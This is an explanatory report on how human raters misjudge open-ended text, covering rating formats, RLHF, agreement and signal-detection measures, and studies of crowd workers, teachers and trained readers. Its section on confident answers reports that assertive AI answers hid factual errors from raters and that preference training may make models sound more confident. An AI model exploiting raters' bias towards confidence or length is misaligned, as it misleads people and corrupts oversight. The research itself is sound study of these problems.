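# How Human Raters Misjudge Reasoning in Open-Ended Text, and How Experts Differ

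## What does a human rater of open-ended text do, and what counts as an error?

A human rater reads a piece of open-ended text and gives it a score, a preference or a verdict. Teachers rate essays, and AI companies have people rate their models' answers. When a question has one right answer, a grader can compare the response with a key. Most writing is open-ended, which means it has no key. Many different essays on one topic can deserve the same high mark, and so can many different replies to a request for advice.

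### The usual rating tasks

The simplest rating task is to give a text a number. Machine translation has unusually detailed rating procedures, and in the simplest of them, Direct Assessment, the rater gives each translation one score. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 100 with descriptions of what the scores mean. A score of 85 or more means the translation conveys the full meaning in natural prose, and 20 or less means someone has to translate the text again. Other scales use a few whole numbers, such as 1 to 5.

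A rater using a rubric checks the text against a list of criteria and adds up the points. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics for legal work that award points for structure, style and substance and deduct points for invented facts or irrelevant material.

A rater can also choose between two texts, which Yang and colleagues call comparative judgment. Some scales let the rater show how strongly they prefer one text. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a 5-point scale between answers A and B, and an 8-point version. The 8-point version has no midpoint, so the rater has to favor one answer.

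Error marking takes more work. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), as *Beyond Prompts* (2026) summarises it, the rater highlights each faulty stretch of text, or span, and gives it a category and a severity. A formula then turns the marks into a score. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) introduced a lighter procedure (ESA), in which the rater marks spans and their severity but not their category, then scores the whole text. Some researchers propose error marking as a remedy for careless reading.

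The last common task is to give a verdict. The rater answers yes or no, or picks from a short list. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, gives the example of "incorrect", "partially correct" and "correct".

Each format leaves out information about the answer. Readers can't tell from a score of 60 which sentence lost it 40 points. A preference for answer A doesn't mean that A is good, since a rater who must choose between two answers with the same wrong date will still choose one.

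### What AI developers do with the ratings

One use is to compare models. On Arena, a public website, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed AI models and votes for one. Arena's *How It Works* explains that the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Anyone may take part. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. The method assigns every AI model a strength *s* and sets the probability that a voter prefers A to B at

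*s*<sub>A</sub> / (*s*<sub>A</sub> + *s*<sub>B</sub>).

It then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall table with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Neon was third with 1513, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. If those points follow the usual Elo scale from chess, voters would prefer Carbon to Neon about 52 times in 100. IT之家 cautions that the table reflects users' subjective preferences and is not an absolute test of ability.

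The other use is training. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant method, in four steps:

1. Raters rank several outputs of a model.
2. If several raters judged the same output, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority.
3. The developer uses the rankings to build a reward model, which can assign a score to any new output.
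4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the original model until it more often produces outputs with high reward scores.

Direct Preference Optimization, a newer method, skips the last two steps and trains the model directly on the preferences. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes a service in which customers supply pairs of responses, one preferred and one dispreferred, and the model becomes more likely to produce the preferred kind. Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the material for Gemini's post-training, the stage after a model has been trained on web pages, code and other bulk data.

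Rubric scores and marked spans can also serve as training data. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people mark the parts of an answer they like and dislike, and a language model rewrites the disliked parts to create more training pairs. In any format, raters' mistakes become part of the training data. If raters regularly approve self-contradictory answers, a reward model trained on their rankings will tend to give such answers high scores.

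### One answer and its flaws

Suppose that someone asks an AI model whether the Titanic carried enough lifeboats for everyone aboard, and the model replies:

> The Titanic carried more lifeboats than British law required. It left Liverpool in April 1912 on its first voyage. The captain, Edward Smith, had decades of experience at sea, so the crew must have known how to load the boats quickly. They had followed the same routine on the ship's earlier Atlantic crossings. If the lookouts had had binoculars, the ship would have missed the iceberg.

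The opening sentence is true, since the law required 16 boats and the ship had 20. But the boats had places for only about 1,180 of the roughly 2,200 people aboard, so the answer to the question is no, and most readers would come away thinking it is yes. This is a **pragmatic flaw**, a fault in how a text serves its reader. Pragmatic flaws include true statements that mislead, irrelevance, and false presuppositions. An explanation of how Captain Smith survived the sinking, for example, would contain a false presupposition, because he died.

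"It left Liverpool" is a **false factual statement**, a wrong claim about the actual world that a rater can check against a record. The ship sailed from Southampton, but its port of registry was Liverpool, which makes the mistake easy to believe.

The sentence about the captain contains a **logical leap**, a step in an argument that needs a further reason to follow from what came before. Smith's experience does not by itself show that the crew was skilled with lifeboats. The missing reason is called the **warrant**, and here it would be something like "experienced captains always train their crews well". Even if the crew had been quick, the leap would remain, because the fault is in the support for the conclusion. Everyday arguments often leave warrants unstated and readers easily supply them, so raters can reasonably differ over how wide a gap must be before it counts against a text.

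A **narrative contradiction** is a statement in a story or long text that cannot be true together with the rest. For example, a ship on its first voyage cannot have made earlier Atlantic crossings. A rater can find the contradiction by remembering the earlier sentence, without checking a history book. The contradiction proves that at least one of the two statements is wrong, but not which one. Here the historical record shows that the sentence about earlier crossings is the wrong one, so it is also a false factual statement. In a novel about an imaginary ship, there would be no record to check, and the rater would have only the contradiction as evidence of an error.

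The sentence about binoculars is a **counterfactual claim**, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. No logbook describes how the voyage would have gone if the lookouts had had binoculars, and it is harder to say what could make such a claim true or false than to say where the ship sailed from.

The word "counterfactual" causes confusion because some authors use it for any statement contrary to fact, including "It left Liverpool". That kind of statement needs a different check from a counterfactual claim in the narrow sense, where only the "if" part has to be contrary to fact and the claim as a whole may be sound. For example, "if the Titanic had stayed in port, it would not have hit the iceberg" is hard to dispute, and a rater who rejected it because the Titanic did sail would have misread it. From here on, "counterfactual claim" has only the narrow sense,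 and "false factual statement" refers to statements like "It left Liverpool".

### When the rater is wrong

In this report, a "flaw" is a problem in the text, and an "error" is a rater's wrong judgement about the text, such as approving a flawed answer or objecting to a sound one.

Some ratings can't be corrected in this way. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters: they may extend the judgement of the system's designers to new cases, give evidence about a matter of fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Someone who simply prefers a shorter answer may be exercising that authority, and no record can refute a preference. But a rater gives incorrect evidence by saying that the Titanic answer has no contradictions.

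Without an answer key, researchers need another way to establish that a rating is mistaken. Yang and colleagues describe three strategies. Researchers can check whether raters agree with one another. They can compare ratings with an outside standard, such as exam marks or verifiable answers. Or they can construct texts that differ in quality in a known way and see whether the ratings reflect the difference. Planting a contradiction in a sound story is an example of the third strategy, and it gives the researcher something close to an answer key for that one flaw.

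### Two kinds of expertise

A historian of shipping would probably question "Liverpool". A teacher who has marked essays for twenty years might know nothing about ships and still catch the leap and the contradiction. The word "expert" covers both the historian's knowledge of the subject and the teacher's practice in evaluating texts, and studies often mix the two.

Yang and colleagues recruited practising lawyers for their knowledge of legal work. *RubricBench* (2026) used nine annotators who have experience evaluating language models and know the fields in question, which include coding and safety. The raters in *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) are professional translators who regularly mark errors under MQM, so each has expertise in both translation and error annotation. ESA raters need to understand the languages but need no training in MQM's error categories.

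An expert rater has knowledge of the subject, practice in evaluating the kind of text being rated, or both, while an untrained, or naive, rater has neither. If translators with years of experience marking errors do better than people with neither, that comparison alone cannot show whether knowledge or practice made the difference. A researcher would also need raters who have one without the other.

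### Agreement and correctness

Developers often check ratings by having two people judge the same texts. Agreement is how often they give the same verdict. Suppose that raters A and B each read 100 texts:

| | B approves | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approves | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A rejects | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 texts, which sounds impressive. But each of them approves nine texts in ten, and two people who did so at random would agree most of the time too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

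κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, 0.90, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. By chance, both raters would approve a text with probability 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 and reject it with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, so *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.82. Kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and negative values mean less.

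Kappa depends heavily on how unevenly the verdicts are split between approval and rejection. If the raters had both approved 45 texts, both rejected 45 and disagreed on the other 10, with each approving five of those, they would still have agreed on 90, but chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also correct for chance agreement and can handle more than two raters. For scores from 0 to 100, Zouhar and colleagues use the average gap between two raters' scores, and they also measure the gap between two scores the same rater gave the same text.

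None of these measures shows that the raters are right. Suppose a contradiction appears in the 5 texts that both raters rejected and in 25 of the 85 that both approved. Both raters have then missed the same 25 of the 30 flawed texts. The table is the same whether or not those 25 texts are sound, so agreement is still 0.90 and kappa is still 0.44.

Raters who share a habit of judgment can make the same errors. Yang and colleagues warn that high agreement may come from cues only loosely related to quality. These cues are often surface features, such as length, confident tone or formatting, which can change while the content stays the same. Two raters who both reward confident prose will often agree, regardless of what the prose says. Low agreement doesn't prove error either. Coyne points out that there is no reason to expect agreement when raters represent the varied views of a population.

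### Sensitivity and response bias

A researcher who knows which texts are flawed can measure raters' judgments better with signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with decisions on uncertain evidence. The theory assumes that each text gives the rater a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong, and that the rater flags the text when this impression passes a threshold, called the criterion. The result therefore depends on the rater's sensitivity, which is how well they separate flawed texts from sound ones, and on their response bias, which is how ready they are to approve or object regardless of the text.

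The calculation needs two proportions. The hit rate *H* is the share of flawed texts that the rater flags, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of sound texts that the rater flags by mistake. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and smaller proportions give negative values. Take a rater who flags 40 of 100 flawed texts and 10 of 100 sound ones. Since z(0.40) is about −0.25 and z(0.10) is about −1.28, d′ is about 1.03. A d′ of 0 would mean the rater could not tell the two groups apart. The bias c is about 0.77. A positive c means the rater tends to answer "no flaw here", and this rater's tendency is strong.

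A stricter rater with the same d′ and no bias would flag about 70 of the flawed texts and 30 of the sound ones. That rater would judge 140 of the 200 texts correctly, against 130 for the lenient one, although both are equally good at telling flawed from sound. The percentage of correct verdicts therefore mixes the ability to detect flaws with bias. A test made up only of flawed texts is worse, because a rater who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

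The same theory relates verdicts on single texts to choices between two texts. If every pair contains one flawed text and one sound one, and the rater does not favour either position, the rater only has to pick the text that seems worse, so the criterion does not affect the choice. A d′ of 1.03 would then correspond to the right choice in about 77 of 100 pairs.

The separation is clean only if the impressions from flawed and from sound texts both follow a normal curve, with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov note that researchers can test this with graded ratings but not with yes/no verdicts. Raters who never flag a sound text, or never flag a flawed one, also pose a practical problem, because their flagging rate is zero for those texts and z(0) is minus infinity. The most common fix is to replace the zero with 0.5 divided by the number of texts, which is 0.005 for 100 texts.

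## Can untrained raters tell good text from bad?

On average, untrained raters can tell a much worse text from a better one when they see the two together. When they score one text at a time, they often can't, and their scores depend on what else they have read. It is less clear how well they judge skilled prose, because trained and untrained readers sometimes prefer different texts and it is hard to say that either group is wrong.

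Much of the evidence comes from crowd workers, who do short paid tasks through websites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

### Stories by people and by GPT-2

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) begins with a survey of 45 papers from 2018 to 2020, all of which relied on Mechanical Turk workers to evaluate open-ended text such as stories, puns and metaphors. In 24 papers the workers used a 5-point scale, and 19 of those papers labelled only its two ends. Fourteen papers did not report the number of raters, 32 omitted the workers' qualifications and 35 omitted their pay. Only one reported how long the workers actually spent on the task.

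The researchers then ran the usual evaluation on texts of clearly different quality. They took 200 prompts from a Reddit forum for short fiction, each with a story by a forum user. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model that had been further trained on stories from the forum, wrote stories for the same prompts. Its grammar was generally fine, but its stories soon drifted away from the prompt. All stories were limited to 150 words. Three workers scored each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability, at 20 cents a story. The workers lived in English-speaking countries and had completed at least 1,000 approved tasks, and each could take part in only one experiment.

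Three English teachers scored the same stories as the workers, using the same interface. They scored the 200 human-written stories first and the GPT-2 stories a week later. Neither the workers nor the teachers knew that a machine had written any of the stories.

| Raters and stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, human stories alone (three days) | 3.86–4.00 | 3.92–4.11 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.37–3.73 |
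| Workers, GPT-2 stories alone | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Workers, side by side: human | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Workers, side by side: GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers, human stories | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers, GPT-2 stories | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

Workers who saw only GPT-2's stories scored them about as high as other workers scored the human ones. The human stories' scores also changed from day to day as different workers did the same task. Their average likability was 3.37 on one day and 3.73 on another. A researcher who ran the task only on the day with the lower score could have reported that people liked GPT-2's stories slightly better. Agreement between workers also varied, with a Krippendorff's alpha for relevance of 0.27 on that day and 0.02 on the other.

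The teachers rated the human stories much higher than GPT-2's on everything except grammar, where the scores were close. Three other certified teachers, hired through the freelance website Upwork, did the same, giving the human stories 4.25 for relevance and GPT-2's 3.02.

The teachers agreed with one another hardly more than the workers did. Their alpha for the coherence of the human stories was 0.14, the same as the workers' on the first day. Two of the teachers later met to discuss 60 stories on which they had differed most. In about a fifth of cases, one of them gave a different score from their own earlier one, and they reached a consensus on 80% of the stories. So a teacher's score for any single story was unreliable, even though the averages over 200 stories clearly favoured the human writers.

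When the workers saw a human story and a GPT-2 story for the same prompt together, GPT-2's relevance score fell from 3.44 to 2.70, while the human stories' scores stayed roughly the same. The gaps between human and GPT-2 stories were then 0.44 for coherence, 0.79 for relevance and 0.49 for likability, between 60 and 70% of the gaps in the first teachers' scores. Much of the teachers' advantage may therefore have come from having something to compare with. They had read 200 human stories before they read any of GPT-2's, whereas the workers who scored GPT-2 alone had read none in that task. The teachers also said that they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle into the scale, and most workers rated only one or two.

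Some workers barely read the stories. Mechanical Turk's timings run too high because workers accept several tasks at once, so Karpinska and colleagues measured the time between submissions instead. One worker averaged 360 seconds per story by Mechanical Turk's timings, but the median time between that worker's submissions was 13 seconds. About 42% of ratings came from workers with a median under 40 seconds. Excluding those workers raised the second-day coherence score for human-written stories from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38. The published results do not show whether the remaining workers would also have given GPT-2's stories lower scores.

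### Recognising a machine's text

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) instead tested whether people could tell machine-written text from human-written text. They had 780 Mechanical Turk workers read five texts each, drawn from stories, local news and recipes. The workers were right 58% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time with GPT-3, its much larger successor from 2020, where guessing at random would give 50%.

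The raters also answered "human" about two thirds of the time in the GPT-3 tests. Based on the published rates, they labelled roughly 36% of GPT-3's texts and 35% of the human texts as machine-written. That gives a sensitivity (d′) close to 0, meaning they could barely tell the two apart, and a bias (c) of about 0.37 towards answering "human".

In the 150 explanations the researchers analysed, workers commented on form nearly twice as often as on content, and most often on spelling, grammar and punctuation. Their reasons also contradicted each other, with some workers taking spelling mistakes as a sign of a human writer and others as a sign of a machine. Many thought a machine could not write about human feelings, such as wanting to be at home with one's family.

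Clark and colleagues then tried three short trainings on 1,170 new workers, all with GPT-3's texts:

- Extra instructions told workers to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. Accuracy was 52%.
- Three practice texts came with the right answer and an explanation. Accuracy was 55%.
- Three practice pairs, each with one human and one machine text, came with the same explanations. Accuracy was 53%.

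Only the practice texts gave a significant improvement over no training, and even that was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. The training did change what workers paid attention to, since the share of remarks about content doubled to 50%. It also made them more confident, as "definitely" answers rose from about 50% to 65%, far more than accuracy did. The published rates imply that d′ rose to only about 0.27 while c fell to 0.14, which means the workers became slightly better at detecting machine-written text and more inclined to suspect it.

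The GPT-3 result is weak evidence about whether people can tell good text from bad, because recognising machine-written text and judging its quality are different tasks. A reader who doesn't know that GPT-3 wrote a recipe may still notice that it never uses the eggs. Readers can also admire a text whose origin they get wrong. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes poetry experiments in which readers identified the author correctly only 46.6% of the time and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. The workers' explanations are more useful here because they show how much the workers focused on spelling and style.

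Later work with models newer than GPT-2 and GPT-3 shows that some people recognise AI text very well. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), nine freelancers read non-fiction articles, half written by people and half by AI. The AI articles in the first batch came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The four readers who did not use AI for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written, a d′ of roughly 0.1. The five who regularly used AI for writing flagged 93% and about 4%, a d′ of roughly 3.2. Both groups were confident, averaging 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5 respectively.

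The five regular users then read four more batches, which included articles by other models and articles the researchers had disguised. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles. Nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right. They knew the words that AI models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and they noticed formulaic structure. The non-users were suspicious of any fancy word or neutral tone.

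Nine people is a small sample, and the researchers chose four of the five regular users because their background resembled that of one very successful reader. But all four did well, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The skill can also fail when a model's writing style changes. One of the five treated slang and contractions as signs of a human author, and missed every article from OpenAI's o1-pro after the researchers instructed it to sound human.

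According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), the leading AI models recognise AI prose about as well as specialised detectors, and can often name the company whose model wrote it. This leaves less reason to ask untrained people to guess who or what wrote a text, but identifying the author is a different task from judging the text's quality.

### Literary prose and trained readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the largest comparison of trained and untrained readers of AI prose. The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all from American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 famous authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were given the same instructions. In a later round, the researchers fine-tuned (further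 trained) a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 of the 50 authors.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without being told which was which. For each pair they chose either the better-written passage or the one closer to the famous author's style. No writer judged their own work. The two groups made 10,920 judgments in all.

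| Comparison | MFA-trained readers: odds ratio (AI chosen) | General readers: odds ratio (AI chosen) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, prompted AI | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Writing quality, fine-tuned AI | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Style, prompted AI | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Style, fine-tuned AI | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

The odds ratios make raters' preferences look stronger than they were. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. With only two passages to choose from, this equals the square of the odds of choosing the AI passage. A ratio of 5.42 therefore means that raters chose the AI passage about 70% of the time. The table's percentages for prompted AI are calculated from this relation, and those for fine-tuned AI are the researchers' own estimates.

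When the AI was only prompted, trained readers preferred the human writing on quality, while general readers preferred the AI's. Random clicking can't explain the general readers' preference, since it would have put them at about 50%. Both groups preferred the fine-tuned AI's writing, so the trained readers were not simply loyal to human writing. The trained readers also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. Their Fleiss' kappa for quality was 0.41 with prompted AI and 0.67 with fine-tuned AI, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 for the general readers.

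*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examined the reasons judges gave. It used the same passages and 28 experts, with 131 lay judges, so it is not an independent replication. Lay judges tended to praise a passage because it flowed well or was easy to follow. The experts wrote about the narrator's point of view, imagery and sentence rhythm, and more often pointed to particular lines. One lay judge complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist famous for very long sentences. That is a mistaken criticism of the imitation, but nobody can correct the judge about what they enjoy reading.

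The trained readers are not a neutral standard either. They came from the same programmes as the writers of the human passages and probably shared some of their tastes. They may also have suspected which passages were AI and marked them down for it. Trained readers were less likely to choose prompted passages that an automatic detector rated as more machine-like. Clichés, a real fault in prose, accounted for only about 16% of that link.

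The AI models in both papers date from 2024. A more recent but much looser test is a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages, as Chakrabarty and colleagues report. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that Claude both picked the human passages and wrote the AI versions, and that some of its picks were not especially good. FlowingData's *ai or human writing passages* (2026) adds that short, isolated passages don't need sustained coherence, and expects that longer ones would favour human writers for now. The quiz also did not compare trained readers with untrained ones. It is still unknown how MFA-trained readers would judge the prose of late-2026 models.

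### Effort, skill, instructions or taste

The 13-second median shows that low effort spoiled some of the Mechanical Turk ratings. Low pay is a less convincing explanation, since 20 cents a story came to at least $14 an hour at the pace Karpinska and colleagues expected. The teachers received a fixed sum, about $20 an hour, so they too could have gained by rushing. Rating 200 stories cost $144 with Mechanical Turk workers and $187.50 with the first group of teachers.

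One way to test for carelessness is to have untrained raters work under supervision. Iskender, Polzehl and Möller (2021), in *Reliability of human evaluation for text summarization*, had 24 crowd workers, 24 laboratory participants and two experts rate each of 50 summaries of discussions from a German telephone company's customer forum. The experts were master's students in linguistics, and the laboratory participants could ask an instructor about the task. The crowd's and the laboratory's average scores correlated very strongly with each other on almost every measure, and both matched the experts less well. If working unsupervised at home had been the main problem, the laboratory ratings should have been closer to the experts'. This points to expertise as the explanation, although an average over 24 people is steadier than a score from two, so the two large groups would tend to match each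 other better anyway.

Using more raters also helps separate carelessness from other problems, because averaging cancels random slips but not habits that the raters share. Iskender and colleagues repeatedly drew three crowd ratings per summary at random and compared them with three ratings from an earlier round. The correlation ranged from about 0.2 to 0.75, depending on the draw. When they split the 24 raters into two groups of 12, the groups' scores for overall quality correlated at 0.87 on average. They recommend about ten raters per summary, whereas three was the usual number in the papers that Karpinska and colleagues surveyed.

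A lack of skill most likely explains the gap in Russell and colleagues' experiment. All nine readers earned $2 an article, did the same task and had to write a paragraph defending each answer, so neither pay nor skipping the text easily explains the difference. But the task was to recognise AI text, and someone good at that may be no better at judging an argument or a plot. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, the effort of the two groups is harder to compare. General readers earned about $15 an hour, while the writers received $75 for ten quality comparisons. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but reading two 400-word passages properly takes about three minutes. People who skim, unlike those who click at random, could well favour smooth prose. None of these experiments tested the effect of pay directly by assigning it at random.

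Unclear instructions affect experts as well. Agreement on overall quality between Iskender and colleagues' two experts rose from a kappa of 0.23 to 0.64 after they discussed their ratings. For summaries written by a simple program, it rose from −0.04 to 0.72. Higher agreement doesn't prove that the ratings improved, but the early figures suggest that the two had understood the criteria differently. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a non-expert and a professional team labelled 90 astronomy items and often disagreed. The paper attributes this to instructions that did not specify how sceptical to be about the phrase "substantially resolved".

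Asking raters a narrower question may help. In *ProactBench* (2026), crowd workers agreed substantially when they rated replies from models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on one short scale. Still, better wording would not remove every difference. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared texts that other raters found easy with texts on which they disagreed. Crowd workers also disagreed more on the difficult texts, as one would expect if those texts were ambiguous. But ambiguity does not explain why crowd workers agreed less with the other human coders even on tasks where those coders agreed well with one another.

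The argument that experts and untrained raters legitimately differ in taste is strongest for fiction. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) analysed 1,471 stories and the preferences of 101 readers, including critics, students and lay readers. The readers fell into a mostly non-expert group that cared about readability and richness of text, and a mostly expert group that cared about themes, rhetorical variety and how emotion changes through the story. On this view, studies of AI fiction contradict each other because their readers want different things.

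But taste cannot explain all of the raters' judgments. Workers scored GPT-2's stories 3.44 for relevance when they saw them alone and 2.70 when they saw them beside a human-written story, although a story's relevance to its prompt doesn't depend on what appears next to it. Readers who preferred readable prose also may not have noticed the weak theme.

A researcher can test this by planting a flaw in only some copies of a text and asking each rater to mark anything wrong before giving a score. Paying a random group of raters more and requiring them to spend longer would show how much effort matters. The researcher can then point out the flaw and ask for a new score. Raters who had already marked the flaw and still like the text are expressing a preference. If other raters read carefully but missed the flaw, and lower their score once they see it, their first score was an error.

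## What sways a rating when the content stays the same?

Padding, a confident tone and irrelevant scientific detail raise ratings in experiments that keep the substance of a text the same, or nearly the same. Most of these shifts are about half a point or less on a seven-point scale. In public votes on AI models, answers with more bold type and more varied vocabulary also win more often, but votes alone cannot show whether the style caused the preference.

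### Confident and hesitant answers

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first asked which errors lower a text's overall score. They collected news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from four AI models, and the reference texts from the same datasets. One group of crowd workers marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained, such as refusing a reasonable request, going off topic or getting a fact wrong. A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important.

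A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusals lowered it the most. Factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less, and the four kinds with no measurable effect were also the rarest. Raters may care more about facts than these estimates suggest. The regression could use only the errors marked by the first group of workers, who agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind, and unreliable marking makes an error's effect look smaller than it is.

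In a second experiment, the three researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and with uncertainty. Other instructions were to use simple or complex language. New workers marked the errors and were advised to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. A change of tone might also change how many mistakes a model makes, so the researchers marked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group saw a factual error.

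| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The workers reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, but the researchers found almost twice as many errors in those as in the hesitant ones. The workers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in hesitant answers, but at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones. Misstatements of the request followed the same pattern. The workers found them in 8.5% of hesitant answers and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the researchers found them in 14.6% and 19.3%.

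The content differed somewhat here, since hesitant answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, which left less to get wrong. The researchers also knew the hypothesis when they marked the answers. With 300 answers spread over five versions, their rates of 12.5% and 24.6% come from roughly 6 and 14 faulty answers, so the true difference could be much smaller. Even if there were no true difference, the workers still reported three times as many errors in the hesitant answers as in the assertive ones.

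Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the explanation that came with an answer while keeping the answer fixed. In their second experiment, 179 people saw a question with an AI model's answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Each answer had nine possible explanations, which combined three levels of confidence ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am not sure") with three lengths. Each step up in stated confidence clearly raised people's estimates, whichever of three AI models had written the explanation. The questions were multiple-choice or short-answer, so the researchers could tell which answers were right, but they caution that the results may not apply to longer, open-ended questions.

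If raters reward confidence, training on their preferences could make models sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues offer some preliminary evidence for this. Overall quality scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive other workers found the answers, although assertiveness may not have caused the higher scores. At the same level of quality, Meta's Llama 2 13B also came across as more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. Meta had trained Llama 2 with RLHF, while Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores without RLHF.

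The comparison is weak because the two models differ in size, training data and much else, and both companies used human preferences. Two of the three researchers also worked at Cohere. But Command's results show that a model's answers can score well without sounding especially confident.

### Length

Steyvers and colleagues also found that longer explanations made people more confident in the answer. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and the model's confidence.

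Long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons. In signal detection theory, this means length changed their bias towards approval but not their sensitivity. A reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that some AI models write before an answer, could have the same effect, since it is usually far longer than any of these explanations.

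In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, and padded them with text designed to be useless, raising their average length from 268 words to 755. They repeated each review's summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions in full. Then they randomly gave each of 458 people either the original or the padded version of one review.

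The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. All of the raters had reviewed papers for the conference or supervised its reviewers, so they had both subject knowledge and practice in evaluation. Padding raised scores by 0.39 points among the 124 supervisors and 0.58 among the ordinary reviewers, but the groups are too small to show that the supervisors were less susceptible. The largest shift was in ratings of whether the review "covers all the required aspects", which rose by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. Preferring a longer review can reasonably be a matter of taste, but the higher coverage ratings were errors because the padded versions covered nothing new.

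In Hosking and colleagues' data, scores rose with length only until answers became repetitive.

### Irrelevant brain science

People who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation is that they have trouble imagining the point of view of someone who doesn't. A circular one is that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding. In 2008, the psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues wrote good and circular explanations like these for 18 findings. They also made versions with irrelevant mentions of brain scans or brain regions.

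*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises an earlier experiment with 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups rated good explanations above circular ones. Adding information about the brain raised the novices' and students' ratings of circular explanations. It did not raise the experts' ratings, and it made good explanations less satisfying to them.

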